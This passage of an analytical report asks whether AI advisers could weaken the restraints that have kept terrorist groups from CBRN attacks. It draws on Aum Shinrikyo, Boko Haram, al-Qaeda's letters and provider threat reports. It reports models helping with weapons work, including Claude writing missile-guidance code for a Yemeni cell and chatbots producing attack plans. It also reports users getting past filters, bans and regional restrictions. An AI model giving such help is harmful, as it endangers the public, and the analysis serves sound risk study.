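Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes partly to the kind of skill each needs. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. This is again the problem of tacit knowledge, which a well-run organisation would have faced too.

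Aum was not well run. Drawing on the work of Danzig and his colleagues and on interviews with former members, Marshall and Juelich describe three ways the cult made an already difficult task harder. Secrecy limited access to people with relevant knowledge. Hierarchy left technical decisions to people who didn't know enough to make them. Rivalry among members encouraged them to push their projects into use without reliable tests.

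Secrecy is the most relevant of these to the question about AI, because a group cannot choose to do without it. A university scientist with a contaminated culture can ask a colleague for help, but in Aum, asking another scientist could mean letting one more person in on a plan for mass murder. The precautions that protect a plot from exposure also keep its members from getting help, so a group has to decide how to balance secrecy against its need for help.

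A larger group is more likely to be exposed, but its size doesn't guarantee that the authorities will notice its activities or understand them. Aum had many members and had already carried out attacks with chemical and biological weapons before March 1995, yet the police did not stop it in time. A closed religious community whose members revere the leader may be better at keeping secrets than most groups.

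### Does Aum's failure show that other groups would fail?

Marshall and Juelich have repeatedly heard law enforcement officers and security specialists argue that Aum's failure shows the risk of bioterrorism is exaggerated. The argument is that if a group with that much money, laboratory space, scientific education and willingness to kill could not make a biological weapon, it is hard to see which group could.

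The argument is sensible as far as it goes, but it depends on several premises, and they are not equally sound.

The argument assumes, among other things, that Aum failed, which is true of its biological programme but only partly true of its chemical one. The cult made and used sarin, a nerve agent, though it killed far fewer people than it might have. Applying the argument to chemical weapons therefore means relying on the low death toll, which is a weaker basis than outright failure.

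The sceptics' argument also assumes that no other group will be better placed than Aum Shinrikyo was. This is plausible for recruits, since few violent groups have attracted so many scientists. It is less plausible for money and manpower, since the Islamic State later had a tax base and tens of thousands of fighters. But the Islamic State's chemical weapons were also crude, which gives the sceptics a second example.

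Two examples are very few. If well-resourced groups each had a one-in-four chance of success, two of them would both fail 56% of the time. The record is therefore good evidence against the idea that money and graduates make success likely, but poor evidence that the chance is close to zero. Even a one-in-twenty chance would matter a great deal for an attack that could kill thousands.

Marshall and Juelich most directly attack the premise that Aum had the necessary expertise. They argue that people treat expertise as something a group either has or lacks, when "biology" covers many separate skills. Endo's record supports them. He was a half-trained virologist working on bacteria with untrained assistants, not the team of experts that the argument depends on.

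They are less convincing on whether Aum failed because of its own peculiarities. They accept that the cult met real scientific obstacles, and argue that secrecy, hierarchy and rivalry made these worse. A sceptic can reply that such faults are normal in a clandestine group. Any group planning mass murder has to be secretive, and many have a leader whom it is dangerous to contradict. If such groups tend to have these faults, Aum's failure is evidence about the next group's chances, even if that group has a better-qualified biologist.

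The remaining premise is that conditions have not changed since the 1990s. This was reasonable for a long time, but AI is now the main reason to doubt it.

### What an AI adviser would have changed

A current model would have helped Endo most where he lacked knowledge. It could have covered the bacteriology he had never studied, as well as the statistics and the engineering, and he could have consulted it without telling anyone else in the cult. For a group like Aum, this privacy may matter as much as the knowledge, because getting expert advice without recruiting an expert eases the trade-off between secrecy and competence.

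There is also some evidence that AI can now coordinate specialised work as well as answer questions. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, distinguishes general chatbots from specialised tools for biological design. Marshall and Juelich reply that chatbots can operate these tools. In their example, a person gave Claude five instructions in ordinary language, and it used 12 design tools to produce hundreds of thousands of candidate molecules that might bind to scorpion toxins. The list was later cut to a few hundred, and laboratory tests confirmed that 17 bound. One person using Claude did design work that might have taken several specialists, although people still had to do the laboratory tests.

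In the clearest real case of AI replacing staff, a cell in northern Yemen used Anthropic's Claude coding tool instead of human software engineers to write missile guidance software, according to Anthropic. The unnamed cell had three weapons programmes and ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. Claude refused many of the requests but not all of them. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours it asked Claude what had gone wrong.

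This looks a good deal like what Aum lacked: technical help in several fields, a reviewer with no stake in the project, and a quick diagnosis after a failure. But Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude took over the software work, while the cell still had to build and launch the rocket.

AI seems to reduce the number of people needed by more in computer crime, where nearly all the work is digital. Anthropic describes individuals and small groups who hacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. A CBRN plot has some digital tasks (reading, planning, design, analysis of results) and many physical ones. AI should reduce the number of people needed for the digital tasks much more than for the physical ones.

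In the invented example, suppose that four of the ten plotters give advice and six do physical work. If AI replaced all four advisers, the chance of exposure would fall from 65% to 47%. That would help the plotters, but much less than cutting the team to two, which would lower the chance to 19%. A team of two would be enough only if the project needed little physical work or machines did it.

Any adviser would have had less effect on how Aum made decisions. Asahara did not need more knowledge to see that waiting two months for a working sprayer might be worthwhile. He was impatient, and the members were afraid of discovery. Even if a model had predicted that a homemade sprayer would probably fail, he could have ignored the prediction, as leaders ignore human advisers. He might have taken advice more readily from a model, which has no rank or rivals, than from a subordinate. But competing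 subordinates might each have brought him a polished, AI-written case for their own project. There is little evidence either way.

The limited evidence on militant organisations comes from Boko Haram. Marshall and Juelich say its factions set up specialised units which use AI to work on complicated questions, pass instructions to other members and help them improve after a failed operation. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. This suggests that an armed group can organise itself around AI advice, although Aum's rigid structure might raise doubts about that.

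Boko Haram's use of chatbots does not suggest that groups using AI get smaller. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that, according to former members, foreign operatives came to train them on chatbots. So the use of AI brought in additional people, at least at first, and gave existing members new jobs. Boko Haram is a large insurgent force with no particular reason to manage with fewer members, but a small cell in a city would have strong reason to, and might use the same tools quite differently.

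### Groups that already have graduates

Some would object that expert recruits were never scarce. Terrorists are often well educated, so if a lack of graduates were the only obstacle, someone would have built these weapons already.

The premise is largely right. Bergen and Swati Pandey examined the education of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets between 1993 and 2005, including the September 11 attacks and the London bombings. According to Bergen's summary, everyone who had masterminded an attack had a university degree. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering, so at least 21 people, or more than a quarter, had a technical education.

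In *Engineers of Jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found something similar in a broader group of 335 terrorists, including jihadists, right-wing extremists and leftists. Engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had gone to university.

These figures are a limited guide to who might build a CBRN weapon. Bergen and Pandey selected participants in unusually ambitious and successful attacks, and these people were probably better educated than the average militant. The five attacks used bombs and hijacked aircraft, for which an engineering education is at least as useful as a biological one, but engineers lack a microbiologist's training. Endo's case shows that a degree in a neighbouring subject may be of little use for a specific task.

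So the objection shows that groups can recruit educated people, but not that they can recruit people with the right expertise. Having educated recruits may even make AI more of a concern. A civil engineer who joins a militant group already knows how to read technical material, plan a project and check a calculation. He lacks knowledge of other fields, which is what a model supplies best.

The objection is stronger as a point about motive. Terrorist groups have had access to technically educated people for decades and have mostly used them for conventional attacks. A shortage of biologists may explain some of that, but the same pattern would also appear if the groups had little interest in these weapons.

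### Very small plots

The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government researcher on biological weapons, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had no accomplices who could have turned him in. But he had a specialist's training and access to highly secure laboratories through his job, which a lone actor with a chatbot would not have. Righetti thinks that technical barriers still make an engineered epidemic by one person or a very small group very unlikely.

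People who act alone can also give themselves away by telling a relative, writing about their plans online, or buying something that makes a seller suspicious. Bergen describes a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State in Cologne who tried to make ricin in 2018, and a doctor linked to the group's Afghan affiliate whom Indian police arrested in 2025 with material suitable for making it. Neither used a weapon. These cases show that the authorities sometimes catch very small plots, but not how often, because the public record misses the plots that nobody noticed.

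The rate strongly affects the comparison between small and large teams. The invented example gives a lone actor a 10% chance of exposure, the same as any member of a group. If people who act alone are more isolated, more erratic or more eager for attention than members of an organisation, the true figure could be several times higher. At 40%, a lone actor would be more likely to be found out than a team of four whose members each carried a 10% risk, since the team's overall chance of exposure would be 34%.

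Such people once had to ask strangers on a forum, or approach a chemist they had met at a mosque or a militia meeting, but can now put their questions to an AI model. This could remove some of the chances for another person to become alarmed, though the company that runs the model receives the questions.

### The record that AI use leaves with the provider

A plot that uses AI in place of people can be exposed in a new way, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can see things that no recruit, neighbour or shopkeeper would. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators find suspicious activity with detection tools and tips from partners, review what the user was doing, identify the person behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts.

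In the example, two plotters have a 19% chance of exposing their own plot, compared with 65% for a team of ten. To bring the total chance of detection back up to 65%, the provider would have to catch about 57% of the plots that the two plotters did not expose themselves. It would have to do so before the attack, and somebody would have to act on the information.

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most detailed public account of what a provider finds. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases, none of which involved terrorists. The users in those cases were working scientists who had evaded the company's regional restrictions. Some were working on state-supported projects, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions,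 the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases are encouraging in some ways. One investigation began when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. That request led Anthropic to a service that dozens of life scientists were using. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, but filters on the stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged had given mostly clerical help.

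Other details are less encouraging. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service for life scientists, the operator was back within days, and the service came to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Two projects on toxins and venoms went ahead with little interference from the filter. Before the bans took effect, the cell in Yemen had tested its rocket and built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Under some customers' agreements, the provider keeps no record of their conversations, so investigators have little to examine.

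Novice terrorists may be easier to catch than these scientists, because the filter is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons. The toxin researchers got through because they were experts working on new compounds with plausible medical uses. Anthropic also regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, but it can't count on users to state it. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that users do not announce a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

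The report also can't be used to work out how many dangerous users Anthropic misses, because it includes only cases that the company detected and chose as its most notable. Nothing published so far shows whether the true detection rate for a terrorist plot is nearer 5% or 95%, so nobody can yet compare it with the 57% in the example.

A ban is also a weaker outcome than what usually follows when a recruit goes to the police. The plotters lose a tool but remain free unless the authorities can identify them and have grounds to act. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with governments and other companies where appropriate, but a false name or a foreign location can make that information hard to use.

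All of this applies only to models that a company hosts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with a provider, so in the example his two-person plot again has a 19% chance of exposure. His model is some months behind the best, but that may matter little if he needs the kind of general scientific advice that Endo lacked.

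## Fear of failure and the preference for reliable weapons

Fear of failure is an attacker's reluctance to risk effort, reputation and members on a weapon that might not work. It depends on how likely the attackers think the weapon is to work, which can differ from the actual chance determined by technical difficulty. A group that wrongly believes a weapon is beyond its abilities will not pursue it, and an overconfident group may waste a year on a project with little chance of success. AI could therefore weaken this restraint by raising the actual chance of success, or merely by persuading people that it has risen.

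Failure does more harm to a terrorist group than to most organisations. In their brief for CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian note that it can be fatal to the members and to the group itself, and that mistakes can also lose it a safe haven or turn supporters against it. Practice can make failure less likely, but it is also dangerous because long experiments give intelligence agencies more chances to detect the group.

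### Why guns and bombs remain the usual choice

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. Like vehicles driven into crowds, these weapons need little technical skill and reliably produce the fear and publicity that attackers want.

Conventional weapons have often killed more people than the unconventional weapons terrorists have managed to use. In June 2016 a lone gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* notes that the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. An ordinary attacker comparing these cases would have little reason to choose anthrax. The comparison is less reassuring about the future, since it doesn't show how many people a more successful release would kill. The letters also frightened the public far more than five deaths normally would,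 and some attackers would count that as success.

Preferring reliable weapons does not stop groups from innovating. The September 11 attackers combined two familiar tactics, hijacking and suicide terrorism. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe how the Islamic State improved its vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria by trial and error, and built armed drones without a state sponsor. The bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's engineers had died.

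According to Broekaert and Clarke, adoption of a new technology usually starts with flawed experiments, followed by refinement, a breakthrough, and eventually countermeasures from the authorities. A group can tolerate flawed experiments with car bombs, because even a poor one may kill people and the next can be better. A chemical or biological project can take months before anyone knows whether it has worked, and if it hasn't, the group may have nothing to show for it.

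### A choice between two attacks

An invented example shows how much better an unconventional weapon would have to become before a group preferred it. Suppose a conventional attack succeeds 80% of the time and has a value of 20 units to the group, based on whatever mix of deaths, revenge and attention it cares about. An unconventional attack succeeds 2% of the time but has a value of 500 units. The expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by the value, is 16 for the conventional attack and 10 for the unconventional one.

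| Attack | Chance of success | Worth if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| Unconventional | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| Unconventional, with AI | 5% | 500 | 25 |
| Conventional, with AI | 90% | 30 | 27 |

If AI assistance raises the 2% chance to 5%, the expected value of the unconventional attack rises to 25 and the ranking reverses. The two attacks have equal expected value at 3.2%, so an attacker who simply maximised expected value could change his mind because of an improvement that looks trivial, from one chance in 50 to one in 31.

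But few groups are likely to reason this way. A group that demands at least a 30% chance of success would reject the unconventional attack whether its chance was 2% or 5%. AI would have to raise the chance fifteenfold, from 2% to 30%, before the group considered it. Such a rule is reasonable for an organisation that can survive only one or two expensive failures. At a 5% chance, about 19 in 20 groups that tried once would fail, even though the average result was good.

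Losses from failed attacks can also make the conventional attack the better choice, even without a fixed minimum. So far the example has treated a failed attack as worth zero. If each failure instead loses the group some units of value, in people and reputation, the expected value of the unconventional attack falls much more, because it fails 95% of the time and the conventional one fails 20% of the time. Once a failure loses the group more than 12 units, the conventional attack is again the better choice, even when the unconventional one has a 5% chance of success.

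AI could also improve the conventional attack. If better planning raised its chance of success to 90% and its worth to 30, its expected value would be 27, slightly more than the 25 for the AI-assisted unconventional attack. The group would still choose the conventional attack, but it would be more dangerous than before.

Some real attacks suggest there is plenty of room for that kind of improvement. Ryan Brobst, writing in Breaking Defense, compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting (14 deaths) with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris (130). He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with. The comparison probably overstates what AI could do, since the Paris attacks also needed a team of men willing to die. Still,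 an attack on the scale of Oklahoma City or Paris comes close to the mass-casualty threshold, and neither needed a CBRN weapon.

### How long would-be attackers keep trying

The example leaves out how long each attack takes to prepare. A conventional one may take weeks and an unconventional one a year or more, and many people give up on difficult projects long before that.

Righetti estimates that, of people willing to spend at least one month trying to develop a biological weapon, 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The number still trying roughly halves each time the duration doubles. He is very unsure of these figures, and his range for the share who would last a year is 2% to 30%.

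There is little direct evidence of how long plotters persist. Rose Hadshar, who did most of this part of the analysis, used public accounts to estimate how long earlier plots had lasted. At least 3 of 13 CBRN plots (23%) lasted a year, compared with at least 1 of 14 plots by lone actors (7%), most of which involved explosives. Arrests ended many of these plots, so some plotters would have continued for longer. But people who give up after five weeks rarely appear in public records, which makes the typical plotter look more persistent than he is. In Righetti's survey of biosecurity specialists and forecasters, the median estimate for lasting a year was 8% in both groups.

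As a rough check, he also looked at how long people keep up dieting, New Year's resolutions and online courses. In one dieting study, 44% of participants remained at six months, well above his figure of 16% for would-be attackers. The comparison is hard to interpret because building a weapon in secret is harder than dieting, but people who intend mass murder may also be unusually determined.

Righetti uses a hypothetical example to explain why persistence matters. Eight of ten people would spend one month working on a weapon, and the other two would spend three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, while three months allow three attempts and a 50% chance overall. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 1.8 (eight people at 10% and two at 50%). If AI lets everyone make three attempts in the first month, all ten have a 50% chance, and the expected number nearly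 triples to five even though nobody has become more patient.

In that case, AI makes the work three times as fast. A smaller speedup would have much less effect. On Righetti's curve, about 4% of those who last the first month would stay to the end of a two-year project. If AI cut the project to 18 months, the share would rise only to 5–6%. For a third of them to stay to the end, AI would have to cut the project to three months.

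Righetti's survey supports this. The median respondent gave science graduates without AI a 0.8% chance of succeeding at the technical work after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. When he combined these answers with the estimates of how long novices would persist, about 85% of the expected successes came from people willing to work for at least six months, though most novices would have stopped before then. He concludes that to raise novices' overall success rate by much, AI would have to speed up those who give up after three to six months, which he considers a comparatively high bar.

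He suggests that people stop early partly because they can switch to something easier, such as ordinary explosives. If so, AI that makes bombs easier to build could shorten the time people spend on harder weapons.

People who expect to succeed may also be willing to try more often, as Righetti notes, though for simplicity he assumes that biology PhDs and beginners are equally persistent. An AI adviser that could always suggest a plausible next step might keep a discouraged person going for another few months. Righetti's estimates don't include that effect, and nobody seems to have measured it.

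### What Boko Haram uses AI for

The most detailed evidence of how an armed group uses AI comes from Juelich, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been involved in 2024. They were therefore mostly describing models much weaker than today's.

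Nearly everything they described was conventional. Members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons and improve explosive devices. When trenches around army bases held up their attacks, commanders asked AI how to get over them. Another former member said the group had once lost 60 of 200 fighters in an attack and had learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

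*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." A bomb maker may lose a hand or his life in a failed experiment. If he trusts an adviser to catch his mistakes, he can try things he would once have avoided, and he may need fewer tests. But the Boko Haram members were using that reassurance to improve weapons they already had.

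The factions' control of access may have encouraged this. HSToday reports that lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up to commanders or a specialist unit. One training session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. People in those positions have to win battles and keep their men alive, so it is not surprising that they asked about trenches and bombs. A junior member with an unusual idea would have had to persuade one of them to ask about it.

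Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The interviewees were relying on memory, and some may have credited AI with lessons they would have learned anyway. For example, a commander who has just lost 60 of his 200 men could think of using smaller units without a chatbot. The factions kept paying for subscriptions and training people, presumably because they thought AI was useful, and this is stronger evidence than the interviewees' recollections.

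Some of the former members, a minority of unknown size, were also open to mass-casualty weapons. It is unclear from the published accounts whether they felt that way before they used AI. So the study supports the view that groups first use AI for familiar weapons, but it does not show that they will keep to those weapons.

### The Delhi bombing

On 10 November 2025 a car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort killed 11 people. The following May, India's National Investigation Agency filed a 7,500-page charge sheet that named ten people, some of them doctors, and linked them to an offshoot of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, according to The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Delhi Red Fort car bomb blast* (2026) reports that the agency charged three more people in June.

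This standard example of terrorists using AI is weaker than it first appears. CSIS says the main accused did the research with ChatGPT and YouTube, but The Pioneer says a different defendant did it and identifies the alleged main perpetrator as a doctor who died in the explosion. The research was about rockets, but a car bomb killed the 11 victims, and neither account says that AI helped with the bomb.

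*Red Fort blast* (Singh, 2026) reports that, according to investigators, the group made its explosives through trial and error. Investigators also allege that it experimented with mounting explosives on rockets and drones. If the allegations are true, the group's members were educated and interested in new methods, but all of those methods were ways of delivering explosives. The press reports do not cover whether they ever considered a biological or chemical weapon, so the case can't show whether fear of failure deterred them from using one.

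### Stronger familiar attacks or more confident novices

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but not to cause a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks. They argue in their CSIS brief that terrorists will mostly use whatever commercial tools are widely available, and that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which AI can't eliminate. Broekaert and Clarke similarly think that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe and the more likely ones only moderately worse, although small gains in efficiency can add up.

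Brobst also expects AI to have its main effect on conventional attacks, but he is more worried about it. He argues in Breaking Defense that better conventional attacks are the most likely violent misuse of AI, and that developers should take them about as seriously as CBRN weapons. His examples include the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. More recent models can, at least in theory, help with much larger plans. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings in American cities.

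The known cases support this view of how attackers use AI now, but they are weaker evidence about how attackers will use it later, because most of the people involved had already chosen guns or bombs and were using models from 2025 or earlier. Dependable weapons can also become only so much more reliable. In the invented example, the conventional attack's chance of success can rise only from 80% to 100%, while an unconventional attack that starts at 2% could become many times more likely to succeed. Even if the conventional attack, worth 30 units, never failed, an unconventional attack with more than a 6% chance of success would have a higher expected value. AI therefore favours conventional attacks only while its help with unconventional ones remains small, or while groups insist on good odds.

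The competing worry is that AI will make novices bold. A person with no scientific training may never have thought seriously about an unconventional weapon because he assumed he would fail. After an evening of getting fluent answers from AI to every question, he might think he has a real chance. HSToday reports that a former Boko Haram commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." He may have had good reason to be confident about bombs and ambushes, which his group already knew well, but he would have much less reason to be confident about a biological weapon.

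False confidence can do harm even if AI leaves the real chance of success at 2%. If 100 people who would otherwise have done nothing each make an attempt because they think they will probably succeed, an average of two will succeed. The effect is harder to judge if the same 100 people had been planning conventional attacks. About 80 of those attacks would have succeeded, compared with two unconventional ones. By the attackers' own scoring, the total would fall from 1,600 units to 1,000. The public would face far fewer successful attacks, but each one could be much worse.

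False confidence may fade once people start work. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI gradually lowered their estimates of how much it was helping them. If would-be attackers react the same way, AI might increase the number who start more than it increases the number still trying six months later. But the participants were not committed to a cause, and someone who is might explain away each setback or ask the model for another plan.

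An AI adviser could also reduce confidence by telling a novice that his plan will probably fail. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is more common among people with violent intentions. Leaders of an established group are probably harder to mislead than a novice working alone, who may have nobody else to ask. They have seen projects fail before and can ask their own specialists whether the model's answer is plausible.

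## Dependence on supporters

The constituency restraint may also lead a group to reject a weapon that it expects to work. The group would lose the approval, money, shelter or recruits that its constituency provides if it killed on such a scale or in such a way.

### A lot of people watching

The classic statement comes from Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, who first asked in 1975 whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons. He recalled in The Washington Times (2007) that other experts were then debating whether terrorists could build a crude bomb. Jenkins had no expertise in weapon design, so he looked at what terrorists wanted. Miller notes in *Catastrophe Update* that none of the main groups of the day, including the IRA, the Basque group ETA and Italy's Red Brigades, had killed in large numbers.

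In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), Jenkins pointed out that terrorists had not done as much damage as they could even with the weapons they already had. He said they wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Mass casualties might not serve their goals and could alienate the population. He suggested that these concerns, along with technical difficulty, might explain why they had not used chemical or biological weapons.

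The argument partly avoids the problem of telling inability from unwillingness. If a group with no chemist doesn't make nerve gas, we learn little about its motives. But a group that has dynamite and doesn't bomb the most crowded place it can reach is probably holding back for a reason other than inability. That reason may not be dependence on supporters. In his 2007 article, Jenkins listed several worries from the 1970s, including that indiscriminate violence would split the group or provoke a crackdown.

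He also wrote there that these constraints were never universal and had begun to erode in the 1980s. *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), a chapter he wrote a year earlier, describes this erosion. The bloodiest incidents killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 11 September 2001. Jenkins thought that long wars had brutalised some groups, that squeamish members had left, and that terrorism had become so common that it took more deaths to make headlines. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had also replaced political agendas. He concluded that many terrorists now wanted many people dead as well as many people watching. Yet even the most fanatical jihadists still argued about whether they could accept Muslim casualties and whether beheadings did them more harm than good.

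This revision weakens the claim about numbers more than the claim about audiences. If it takes more deaths to make headlines, a group that wants attention has a reason to kill more people. Supporters restrain the group only if they object to the killing, which depends heavily on who dies.

### Al-Qaeda's letters on Muslim deaths

Al-Qaeda's private letters are better evidence of what its leaders feared than its public statements, which they wrote to impress people. In 2005 its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in a letter that their strongest weapon, after God's help, was the support of ordinary Muslims in Iraq and nearby countries (The Washington Times, 2005). According to the *Zawahiri Letter Summary*, he advised Zarqawi to avoid anything those Muslims would not understand or approve of, stop attacking Shia Muslims and keep excessive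 violence to a minimum.

That November, Zarqawi's group bombed hotels in Amman, the capital of Jordan. Another senior figure, Atiyah, then sent Zarqawi a long letter of rebuke, which American forces later found in the house where they killed him. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, published it in *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (2006). Atiyah asked what use successful strikes were if they led ordinary Muslims to think the cause unjust. He reminded Zarqawi of what had happened in Algeria, where Atiyah had fought in the 1990s, and told him to consult the leadership before any more large operations. Atiyah was worried about a conventional bombing, so this restraint can apply to attacks far smaller than a CBRN catastrophe.

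Osama bin Laden had the same concern. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill et al., 2012) examines 17 documents from the house in Pakistan where American forces killed him in May 2011. He publicly blamed Muslim suffering on the West and corrupt rulers, but privately complained about what other jihadists were doing to Muslims. He thought regional groups were routinely invoking a religious exception, meant to be rare, that permits some attacks that kill bystanders, and that the movement had lost a great deal of sympathy as a result. In 2010 he asked Atiyah to draft a memorandum committing these groups to consult the leadership, avoid such deaths and apologise for any that occurred.

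In the *Letter from UBL to Atiyatullah al-Libi 2* (2011), dated a week before his death, bin Laden mentioned that al-Qaeda's members in Yemen were planning operations with poison. He asked Atiyah to be careful about doing this without a full study of the likely political and media reaction, and of how the public would see the fighters. This is unusually direct evidence that concern for supporters applied to unconventional weapons as well as bombs. But bin Laden did not ask for a ban, and he did not say who the victims would be.

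Lahoud and colleagues caution that the collection is a small part of what the raid reportedly recovered, that the government chose what to release, and that nobody can be sure all of bin Laden's letters reached their recipients.

The messages that did arrive often changed little. Regional groups wanted the al-Qaeda name but did not consult bin Laden about operations or would not follow his instructions. Atiyah and a colleague had to threaten the Pakistani Taliban with public measures over its indiscriminate attacks on Muslims. A leader who worries about supporters can restrain a group only if its members obey him.

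The letters also show much less reluctance to kill non-Muslims. Bin Laden wanted his allies to stop attacks that killed Muslim civilians so they could concentrate on the United States. Lahoud and colleagues suggest that the fame of the September 11 attacks may have been one reason other groups began to adopt al-Qaeda's name. If so, killing thousands of outsiders helped al-Qaeda gain followers, although al-Qaeda also lost its Afghan sanctuary in the war that followed.

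### Agents that spread

A group can set off a bomb where few of its own people will be, but it cannot control where infected people carry a contagious disease. Jenkins argued in 1977 that radioactive contamination posed a similar difficulty because the attackers could not stop the harm even after they had achieved their political aims.

Al-Qaeda's leaders were alarmed by the reaction to a few hotel bombings, and an engineered virus could kill far more Muslims than those bombings did. Righetti's central estimate is that such a virus would kill 2.5 million people if it caused an epidemic. Muslims are about a quarter of the world's population, so as a rough estimate, more than 600,000 of the dead would be Muslims if the deaths fell evenly. Epidemics do not spread evenly, but even a tenth of that number would be more than 60,000.

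Byman and Subrahmanian write in their CSIS brief that the Islamic State, a more brutal group, also has constituents and would not want large numbers of them to fall ill. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, an article on the lessons of COVID-19, suggests that the pandemic might discourage groups with limited goals, because widespread harm could hurt their supporters and turn those supporters against them. The pandemic might instead encourage a group that wanted the world to end.

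Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are known for using chlorine, mustard gas and ricin, which fit this account because they cannot pass from one person to another. Both organisations also tried to buy, steal or develop biological agents, according to War on the Rocks, but nobody died as a result.

It is harder to show that they preferred agents that are not contagious. Chlorine and ricin are also much easier to get than a contagious virus, so a group that lacked skill would end up with the same weapons as a group that feared infecting its supporters. Rueben Dass, who compared the two organisations' CBRN efforts, attributes their failure to carry out large attacks mainly to poor technical capabilities and difficulty getting materials. Records of leaders choosing between agents they thought they could make would be much better evidence of a preference.

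If the preference is real, it affects how to interpret the research on uplift, because the largest laboratory trial and Righetti's risk model both concern viruses, the kind of weapon that a group with supporters has most reason to avoid.

### Comparing many groups

Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023), in *Breaking taboos*, did a statistical study of 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 to learn why a few pursue CBRN weapons and most do not. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue these weapons and to use them. Asal and colleagues think such groups are willing to violate accepted standards to shock people, and that CBRN weapons are part of the same strategy.

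The finding is consistent with a constituency restraint, since a group anxious about public opinion would presumably avoid both kinds of attack. It does not test that restraint directly, because destroying shrines is not a direct measure of how much a group depends on the people around it. Some groups destroy other communities' shrines with their own supporters' approval. The pattern could also come from ideology, and the data end before the Islamic State made mustard gas.

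Researchers could test this more directly by checking whether groups that rely heavily on local people are less likely to seek CBRN weapons. Even that comparison could mislead, because popular groups tend to have more money and members, which make a weapons programme easier. They might pursue these weapons more often than isolated groups, even if their supporters were holding them back. Researchers would have to compare groups with similar resources, but so few groups have pursued these weapons that close matches would be scarce. For now, the evidence for this restraint is mostly what leaders wrote and did.

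### Would the restraint survive AI?

The argument that AI assistance leaves this restraint intact has four premises:

- The group depends on people who could withdraw their support.
- Those people would object to a mass-casualty attack, however the group got the weapon.
- Its leaders expect this reaction and can stop members who would go ahead anyway.
- AI assistance does not change the dependence, the reaction or the leaders' control.

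Dependence on supporters is easiest to show for insurgents, who live among the people they claim to fight for. *Letter Regarding Al Qaida Strategy* (2013), a captured letter published by the Combating Terrorism Center, attributes the Afghan resistance's victory over a foreign enemy to the support of the Afghan public. A cell that lives on its members' wages has less support to lose, and a person with no supporters has none to lose.

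Supporters' objections are most predictable when the victims would include their own families, as in an epidemic or a gas attack on a nearby town. They are least predictable for a chemical attack on a distant enemy city, which would horrify some supporters but which others might celebrate. The main restraint on such an attack may be its technical difficulty, which AI could reduce.

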